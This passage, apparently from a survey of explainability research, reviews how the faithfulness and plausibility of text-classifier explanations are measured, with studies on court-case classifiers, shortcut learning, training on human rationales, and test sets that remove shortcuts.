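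ISR (Instance-Specific Rationale Extraction) scores tokens in seven ways, including LIME, integrated gradients, attention and random scoring. It collects high-scoring runs of at least five tokens. For each case, it keeps the combination of scoring method and length that scores best on a measure of how much masking changes the classifier's prediction.

The table gives the normalized scores, along with F1 on the highlighted text alone and on the remaining text. Higher values are better in the first three numeric columns, and lower values are better in the last.

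| Method | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | F1, highlights only | F1, highlights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

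MaRC clearly does best on both normalized scores. However, it searches for a mask with the properties that these scores measure, so a high score mostly shows that the search succeeded. ISR's selection rule resembles comprehensiveness, and ISR beats every individual scoring method on comprehensiveness but does hardly better than random on sufficiency. The length of the highlights doesn't seem to explain MaRC's lead over ISR, because MaRC highlighted about 520 tokens per case on average and ISR about 570.

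LIME's highlights had almost the same comprehensiveness as random ones (0.46 against 0.45), but removing them reduced F1 more than removing any other method's highlights did. Attention's highlights were close to random on both normalized scores, yet the classifier reached an F1 of 0.73 on them alone, nearly as good as with the full text. Namazov and colleagues attribute such differences to F1 depending on which label the classifier predicts, while the normalized scores depend on its confidence. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

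Removing random text lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, which is close to the score from guessing when half of the cases are violations. Much of the drop in the last column may therefore come from deletion itself rather than the loss of particular words.

For the human evaluation, the team chose ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five concerning the right to a fair trial (Article 6) and five concerning private and family life (Article 8). One lawyer read the facts without the Court's conclusion and marked the passages that supported a violation. A second lawyer, who did not know the cases, then judged 30 documents, each containing only the passages that MaRC, ISR or the first lawyer had selected from one case. The second lawyer decided whether the passages together supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

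| Passages selected by | Supportive and sufficient | Neither | Number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer | 8 | 2 | 91 |
| MaRC | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| ISR | 1 | 9 | 108 |

The second lawyer gave the same answer to both questions for every document. The first lawyer's passages failed in two Article 8 cases, where the passages from MaRC and ISR also failed. Perhaps the facts of those cases were not enough for anyone to infer a violation. In the other eight cases, MaRC's passages passed three times and ISR's once.

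With ten cases, only the larger differences are convincing. An exact paired test on these verdicts gives a p-value of 0.02 for the first lawyer against ISR, 0.06 for the first lawyer against MaRC, and 0.5 for MaRC against ISR. MaRC's large advantage in the deletion tests did not produce a detectable advantage in the lawyer's verdicts.

### Broken fragments and wrong reasons

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons for predicting a violation differ substantially from those of legal experts. The lawyer's judgements could also mean that the lawyer could not make sense of the explanations. For *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about an eviction, ISR returned a string of fragments such as "in moscow" and "on appeal". The lawyer's comment, which began with "Random words", describes the fragments fairly but does not show which facts the classifier used.

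A classifier might rely on a sentence that a lawyer would also choose, while the extraction method highlights only five tokens from the middle of it. The legal experts noticed that highlights often stopped just before or after a key term. Some fragments were still readable and potentially relevant. In a Slovak case about the sale of a flat, MaRC highlighted that the court had postponed three hearings because the defendant was absent, which could matter to whether the proceedings took too long.

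The classifier may also have relied on things with no legal meaning, like dates and section numbers. If so, the fragments are faithful to the classifier, and the lawyer was right to reject them as reasons. There is good evidence that classifiers can learn such shortcuts from court data, but the lawyer's judgements don't show whether that happened here or the fragments were badly cropped.

One control would expand every fragment to its full sentence, to show how many explanations fail only because the fragments are unintelligible. Another would cut the first lawyer's passages into pieces as short as ISR's, to show how often good reasons fail when shortened. If the second lawyer rejected most of those pieces too, the gap between eight and one would be mainly due to format.

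The first lawyer's passages also had normal capitals and punctuation, while the extracted text was in lower case, with spaces before punctuation and placeholders for characters the software did not recognize. The second lawyer could easily have guessed which passages a person had chosen.

Since lawyers' time is expensive, the team tested whether language models could do the second lawyer's job. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and SaulLM, which specializes in law. They had each model rate the 30 documents on both questions, with and without examples of the lawyer's verdicts. The highest kappa between a model and the lawyer was 0.29, for Llama on sufficiency without examples, and the lowest was −0.12, for Mistral on the same task.

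Even 0.29 is misleadingly high, because Llama called 27 of the 30 documents insufficient. Mistral rejected nine of the first lawyer's ten selections as insufficient, and the second lawyer had rejected the only one it accepted. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so stronger ones might do better. But even a language model that agreed perfectly with the lawyer would measure only plausibility.

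### Using explanations to predict the model

Another approach tests whether explanations help people understand how a model behaves. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, trained convolutional networks on product reviews and on scientific abstracts from computer science, mathematics and physics. Crowdworkers judged the reviews, and students and graduates in relevant subjects judged the abstracts. Right answers scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unsure, and wrong answers scored -1 if confident and -0.5 if unsure, so guessing should average about 0.

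In one task, participants saw the top three words for two classifiers that gave a text the same label, and chose the more reasonable classifier. One classifier was clearly better, with an F1 of 0.90 versus 0.81 on reviews and 0.94 versus 0.85 on abstracts. With LIME, participants scored −0.02 on reviews and 0.03 on abstracts, no better than chance. The other methods also did poorly. The best score was 0.12 on abstracts, from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that highlights short phrases.

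In another task, participants saw only three words and had to guess which label the classifier had given with high confidence. LIME scored highest, with 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for random words. It still scored 0.64 on both datasets when the classifier was wrong, so its words pointed to the predicted label and not simply to the correct one.

These results are compatible if both classifiers had learned some sensible words. LIME would then find words that support the label for each, and both explanations would look reasonable. Likewise, a chemist who accepts LIME's highlights for two classifiers may have little idea which will do better on new abstracts.

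Some participants gave lower ratings to highlights that ran across the end of a sentence, much as the lawyers disliked clipped fragments. They also tended to prefer explanations with more highlighted text, which is another way presentation can affect how people judge the model.

An explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour without being faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions explained by punctuation and would make better decisions, but the highlights would never show what the model had used. The label-guessing task has a similar weakness, because a program that knew the predicted label could pick words typical of that label without consulting the classifier again.

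*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) replaces the human participants with a language model, GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini received a passage, a question and another model's answer, then predicted how that model would answer a second question about the same passage. It made this prediction either with or without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy over 1,204 pairs of questions.

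| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentences | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The words and sentences came from a method that, like LIME, alters the input and observes the output. The highlighted words were useless for prediction, perhaps because a word or two out of context reveals little about how the model processed the passage. The task was question answering and the predictor was not a person, so the result may not apply to a chemist looking at LIME's highlights.

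The step-by-step reasoning was the most helpful, but most of the benefit apparently came from information about the passage that any model would need. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' outputs, accuracy still rose by 18 points on average, three quarters of the gain for Llama itself.

### Rationales that language models select themselves

Brandl and Eberle also tested whether language models select faithful rationales for their own classifications, using film reviews and the news articles about forced labor. They masked the chosen words a few at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. The models' rationales were at least as faithful as the human ones, especially for the first 10% of words masked. Early on, masking the models' choices also had more effect than masking words chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation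 (LRP), which outperformed gradient × input.

The comparison with human rationales is reasonably fair, but the one with LRP is not. People and models only marked words, without ranking them, so Brandl and Eberle ordered the marked words by testing which ones lowered the model's preference most. For LRP, they used its own ranking. When they masked the models' choices in random order instead, the early drop in preference was much smaller. The models may therefore be good at choosing relevant words without being able to rank them by importance.

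On the long news articles, the preference for the correct answer sometimes fell sharply and then recovered as more words were removed. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing an influential phrase can change the meaning of the evidence around it, as might happen when an article contains both an accusation and a denial. If so, the order of deletion matters, and adding up separate scores for each word cannot fully describe how the model processes such a text.

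## Experiments that change what the model relies on

Researchers can also study agreement by changing what a classifier relies on and checking whether its explanations then match an expert's choices more closely. Santosh and colleagues did this in 2022 with cases from the European Court of Human Rights, after finding that their classifier had learned to use the layout of the Court's documents as a shortcut.

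### Paragraph numbers and the word "represented"

The classifier, built on LegalBERT, predicted from the facts of a case whether the Court had found any violation. Removing the paragraph numbers from the test cases lowered its macro-F1 from 81.2% to 51.2%, about the same as guessing.

The numbers were informative because most training cases labeled as having no violation were inadmissible, meaning the Court had rejected them on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without examining the complaint. In an admissible case, a separate section on procedure comes before the facts and gives the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. The dataset leaves that section out, so the numbering of the facts starts partway through. In an inadmissible case, the facts usually open with a standard sentence about who represented the applicant.

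| Training cases | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Share containing "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |

A rule that predicted "no violation" whenever the word "represented" appeared, and "violation" otherwise, would be right for about 75% of these cases. The neural networks had learned something similar. Inserting "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation could flip their prediction.

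A classifier trained on cases without paragraph numbers had a macro-F1 of 82.7%, slightly higher than the original. The 30-point drop therefore shows how heavily the original classifier relied on the numbers, not how much useful information they contained. The drop may also be so large because some inadmissible cases are too short to have numbered paragraphs, so the classifier could have learned to treat missing numbers as a sign of no violation.

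### Finding and suppressing irrelevant clues

Paragraph numbers are easy to delete, but other clues are spread throughout the text. To find suspicious words, Santosh and colleagues trained decision trees, three levels deep, to predict the outcome from single words. They noted which words the trees used, removed them and trained new trees, repeating this several times. A statistical filter discarded words that were too rare to matter.

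A legal expert on the Court then sorted the list. She judged a word relevant if it could play a part in legal reasoning by itself. For the violation task, she rejected "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Sorting the list takes far less time than marking rationales in hundreds of cases.

Her choices for the other tasks are more debatable. For the task of predicting which articles of the human-rights convention an applicant had invoked, she rejected words such as "detained" and "investigation". Neither word settles a legal question alone, but a lawyer reading about an unlawful detention would probably mark a passage that contained "detained". Suppressing such words could remove good evidence as well as bad.

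The team suppressed the rejected words by adversarial training, and did the same for the length of the text and the country the applicant was suing. The main network has an encoder, which turns the text into an embedding, and a classifier, which predicts the label from it. The team added small networks called discriminators, which try to work out the country, the length and the rejected words from the same embedding. Each discriminator learns to reduce its own error, while the encoder and the classifier learn to minimize

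L_label − Σ λ_k L_k

Here L_label is the classifier's error, L_k is the error of discriminator k, and λ_k sets how strongly to suppress that clue. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the encoder to increase the discriminators' errors. In practice, a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and each discriminator passes the encoder's output forward unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal on the way back. If this works, the encoder's output no longer reveals the country, so the classifier cannot use that information.

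### Agreement before and after

Santosh and colleagues scored each paragraph with integrated gradients and measured precision@Oracle, the share of the top-ranked paragraphs that an expert had also marked. Each of their four tasks had 50 test cases with rationales, except the violation task, which had 25.

| Task | Random choice | Ordinary classifier | All clues suppressed | F1, ordinary | F1, suppressed |
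|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2% | 29.7% | 34.5% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Articles invoked | 36.7% | 39.1% | 44.8% | 78.1% | 77.5% |
| Articles violated | 36.7% | 40.1% | 46.0% | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Articles violated, given those invoked | 36.7% | 41.4% | 44.9% | 77.4% | 78.7% |

(F1 is macro-averaged in the first row and micro-averaged in the others.)

Agreement rose on every task, while F1 changed by at most 1.3 points. Removing the paragraph numbers produced part of the increase. Adversarial training produced a further gain, which was significant at the 5% level on the first three tasks but not on the fourth (p = 0.07). The last three tasks use the same 50 cases, so their results are not independent.

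The expert also rated highlighted text from 40 cases on two scales from −2 to 2, where higher was better. She saw the output of two classifiers in random order, one trained without paragraph numbers and one with all the clues suppressed. Her average rating for whether the highlights were enough to support the prediction rose from 0.15 for the first classifier to 0.55 for the second, while her average for avoiding irrelevant words rose only from 0.48 to 0.63. The paper gives no standard errors for these averages.

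This expert was one of the paper's authors. She chose the words to suppress and marked the rationales for the violation task, so her ratings and the first row of the table partly measure whether the classifier had come to match her view of what is irrelevant. The other three rows are better evidence because their rationales came from the lawyer in Chalkidis and colleagues' earlier study, who did not help choose the words.

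In this study, low agreement did indicate a real problem. The ordinary violation classifier matched the expert hardly better than random paragraphs did, and it was relying on the numbering. The agreement score alone could not have revealed this reliance, which the team found by examining the data and removing the numbers.

Most of the gap remains unexplained. On the articles-invoked task, suppressing the clues raised the classifier's agreement with the lawyer from 4% to 13% of the distance between random choice and perfect agreement. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the classifier had switched to other irrelevant clues that their method did not find. Errors in integrated gradients could also contribute, as could the lawyer's choices, since lawyers often disagree about which facts matter.

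### Training classifiers on human rationales

Researchers can use human rationales to teach a classifier what to look for, instead of what to ignore. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this with medical experts. Its classifiers used pathology reports to predict which of 69 sites in the body a cancer had started in. Specialists had marked the words that justified the site, about 14 words in a report of nearly 600.

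The team added 96,679 of these rationales to the training data as short texts of their own, each with the same label as its report. For comparison, they trained another version with the same number of extra full reports. These are the results for the better of their two classifiers:

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales only | 78.0% | 42.6% |
| Reports without their rationales | 90.0% | 57.9% |
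| Full reports | 90.0% | 59.7% |
| Full reports and rationales | 90.4% | 61.7% |
| Full reports and more reports | 90.8% | 62.5% |

Adding rationales helped a little, but less than adding reports. Cutting the rationales out of the training reports had no effect on accuracy, so although the specialists' words were good evidence for the label, the rest of a report must contain enough information to identify most sites. Macro-F1 fell slightly without the rationales, so they seem to have mattered more for rare cancers.

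Metzner and colleagues found that attention weights agreed best with human rationales when they trained the classifier on both reports and rationales. For one of the classifier's two attention mechanisms, however, extra reports raised agreement about as much. The researchers measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness only to judge the quality of the human rationales, so the study doesn't show whether the classifier's explanations became more faithful. Selecting rationales by their sufficiency did not reliably improve the classifiers.

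*Can Human Clinical Rationales* used attention, but *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* measured agreement with LIME and SHAP. Its training method gives the classifier a rationale and, separately, random words from the same text, and rewards it for scoring the correct label higher on the rationale than on the random words. A weight sets how much this reward counts relative to ordinary classification. For each combination of classifier and dataset, the team tried a range of weights and picked a good compromise by hand.

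LIME's agreement with the rationales, measured by AUPRC, rose in all nine combinations. In eight of them, it rose by 0.4 to 2.5 points, and accuracy changed by less than one point. In the ninth, a TF-IDF classifier of hate speech, agreement rose by 7.0 points but accuracy fell by 9.4 points. The team chose the compromises using results on the test data, so the real gains are probably somewhat smaller.

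The faithfulness results were mixed. Sufficiency improved in most of the nine combinations, by up to 0.40, while comprehensiveness mostly fell slightly. The improvement in sufficiency is hard to interpret because the training included short groups of words. A classifier trained on these will be more confident when a test gives it only LIME's top words, whether or not it now processes full texts differently.

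Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, used rationales to guide attention instead. They trained four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets, adding a penalty when attention in the last layer differed from the human rationale. Average F1 improved in only six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model.

The most interesting gain was in detecting arguments about topics that were not in the training data, where guidance raised BERT's F1 from 0.69 to about 0.79. On familiar topics, BERT gained only 1%. This would be expected if BERT had been relying on topic-specific vocabulary and had learned from the rationales to recognize arguments more generally. But the other three models did worse on new topics with guidance than without it.

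The study measured the sufficiency of the human rationales for BERT and Pythia, but not whether explanations of the guided models agreed better with people. Guidance did not bring the sufficiency scores closer to zero, which it should have done if the models had come to rely on the words in those rationales. Sufficiency before training also did not predict which datasets would benefit.

Rationales can also help make agreement more even across texts about different groups of people. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, trained RoBERTa on HateXplain to predict both the label and the words that annotators had marked. They also used adversarial training to make it harder to tell from the encoder's output which group a post was about. The table shows agreement for integrated gradients and the largest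 difference in agreement between any two of eight groups.

| Training | Accuracy | AUPRC | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Labels and rationales | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Labels and adversarial training | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| All three | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Agreement and accuracy rose together, and the pattern was the same with SHAP. Most of the gain in agreement came from the rationales, while the adversarial training narrowed the gap the most.

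The exact size of these effects is uncertain. Talukdar and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.2% for ordinary RoBERTa in one comparison and 74.8% in another, so their full method gains either 7.0 points or 1.5. They also give BERT's gap as 0.08, although its best and worst groups score 0.58 and 0.47, a difference of 0.11. They did not measure faithfulness.

### When agreement becomes the target

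Training a classifier to agree with human rationales can raise its agreement score, but it also makes the score weaker evidence about what the classifier uses. The score can rise because the classifier starts using the words people marked, or because training changes only the part of its calculations that the explanation method examines. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimize for it.

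In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) built a hate-speech classifier from BERT. BERT's attention mechanism has many heads, each of which produces its own set of weights. They trained one head to match human rationales and used its weights as the explanation. Agreement with the rationales, measured by IOU-F1, rose from 0.130 for ordinary BERT to 0.539, while accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 69.6% against 69.0%. Comprehensiveness went from 0.447 to 0.417, so deleting the highlighted words affected the prediction no more than before.

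Eilertsen and colleagues did not report LIME explanations of their own classifier, but they included LIME results for an earlier BERT whose attention was trained on the same dataset's rationales. Its LIME explanations had a token F1 of 0.452, compared with 0.468 for ordinary BERT. This is only weak evidence that training attention on rationales leaves LIME's results unchanged, because agreement for that model's attention weights had not improved either.

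Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, studied the problem by training with one explanation method and scoring with others. They trained a version of RoBERTa on sentences from film reviews, with a penalty for disagreement between its explanations and human rationales. The table gives agreement as ROC-AUC on a scale from 0 to 100, where random scores would get 50. ALTI and DecompX, which were not used in training, trace information through all the layers of the network.

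| Training | Last-layer attention | ALTI | DecompX | F1, same dataset | F1, other film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Last-layer attention guided | 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3% | 91.9% |
| Attention in all layers guided, with close agreement required | 63.2 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1% | 89.2% |

Guiding attention in the last layer more than doubled the agreement score for that layer, but the DecompX score hardly changed. By the last layer, each word's vector already contains information from the other words, so the network can attend to a marked word while still using information from unmarked ones. A researcher who looked only at the first column would wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned to rely on the words people chose.

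A constraint on attention through all the layers was harder to satisfy in this way. When the team required close agreement, the scores rose for every method, which suggests that the classifier really had come to rely more on the marked words. But it became less accurate, including on film reviews from another source, and classifiers with higher agreement were not consistently better on new kinds of text.

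This result makes it hard to explain why guiding only the last layer slightly improved F1 on the other reviews. Ferreira and colleagues ran each version 15 times and found that the guided classifiers mainly had fewer very bad runs. The benefit does not seem to have come from greater reliance on the marked words.

LIME has an advantage here because it depends only on how the classifier's output changes when words are removed. Changing the attention weights cannot improve LIME's agreement with experts unless it also changes the classifier's output on altered texts. Researchers who train with attention should therefore score with LIME or another method they did not train on. Even then, a classifier could learn to give sensible outputs for texts with deleted words while still using a shortcut on intact ones.

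### Testing without the shortcut

A good reply to this criticism is that training on rationales can also remove shortcuts. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* argues this for its own method, which does not use LIME during training. The training changes how the classifier decides, and LIME then describes the changed classifier. If this is what happens, a more convincing explanation is a sign that the classifier has improved, not that its shortcuts are better hidden.

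Accuracy on ordinary test data cannot show whether a model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut usually works there too. Kamp and colleagues point out that guidance may fail to raise F1 because it steers a model away from a shortcut that had been boosting its score. Checking for this requires test data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

Take the earlier classifier that labels chemistry abstracts "modeling" because they contain "Elsevier". Suppose researchers train it on chemists' rationales, after which its explanations highlight "simulation". They then test it on ordinary abstracts and on a set in which every topic has the same share of Elsevier papers. These accuracies are invented:

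| Classifier | Explanation highlights | Accuracy on ordinary abstracts | Accuracy when publisher is unrelated to topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Elsevier | 92% | 65% |
| After training, shortcut removed | simulation | 86% | 85% |
| After training, only the explanation changed | simulation | 92% | 65% |

A chemist would approve of both trained classifiers, and the one that still uses the shortcut does better on ordinary abstracts. Only the last column shows which classifier learned what the chemists intended.

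Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, ran this test on images. They trained classifiers to recognize an item of clothing placed on a photograph. In the training data, the type of clothing was correlated with an irrelevant clue: a colored square in the corner, the kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. They then tested the classifiers on images in which the clue was random. The human rationale was the outline of the clothing.

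They compared two ways of using the rationale. One penalized explanations that gave weight to anything outside the clothing. This raised the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy on the new images by at most 1.6 points. The other also trained the classifier on images that showed only the clothing. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the explanations less. They chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same new images, so both accuracy gains are best cases.

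Training on the clothing alone worked best against the colored square and the background, because cropping the image to the clothing removes both. It worked less well against the tint, which also covers the clothing. The same limit would apply to texts. Training on rationales can hide "Elsevier" from a classifier, but any shortcut in the marked words themselves, such as a writing style that differs between hospitals, remains.

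Agreement improved less for LIME, SHAP and occlusion than for the gradient-based methods, which the team had used in training. Faithfulness did not consistently rise with agreement or accuracy. When clothing and background were strongly linked, training on the clothing alone made the classifier more accurate on the new images and less dependent on the background, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. For the colored square, Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that a combination of methods shifted the explanations towards the clothing more than it shifted the classifier. The original explanations looked wrong because they pointed to the square, but they were accurate.

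Few of the text studies include a test like this. One such test removed the paragraph numbers from the court cases and showed that the ordinary classifier had relied on them. Santosh and colleagues could have similarly tested their final classifier by adding the standard sentence with "represented" to a random half of the test cases, regardless of outcome. For the hate-speech classifiers, a suitable test set would contain as many harmless posts as hateful ones about each group, so that mentioning a group no longer helped predict the label.
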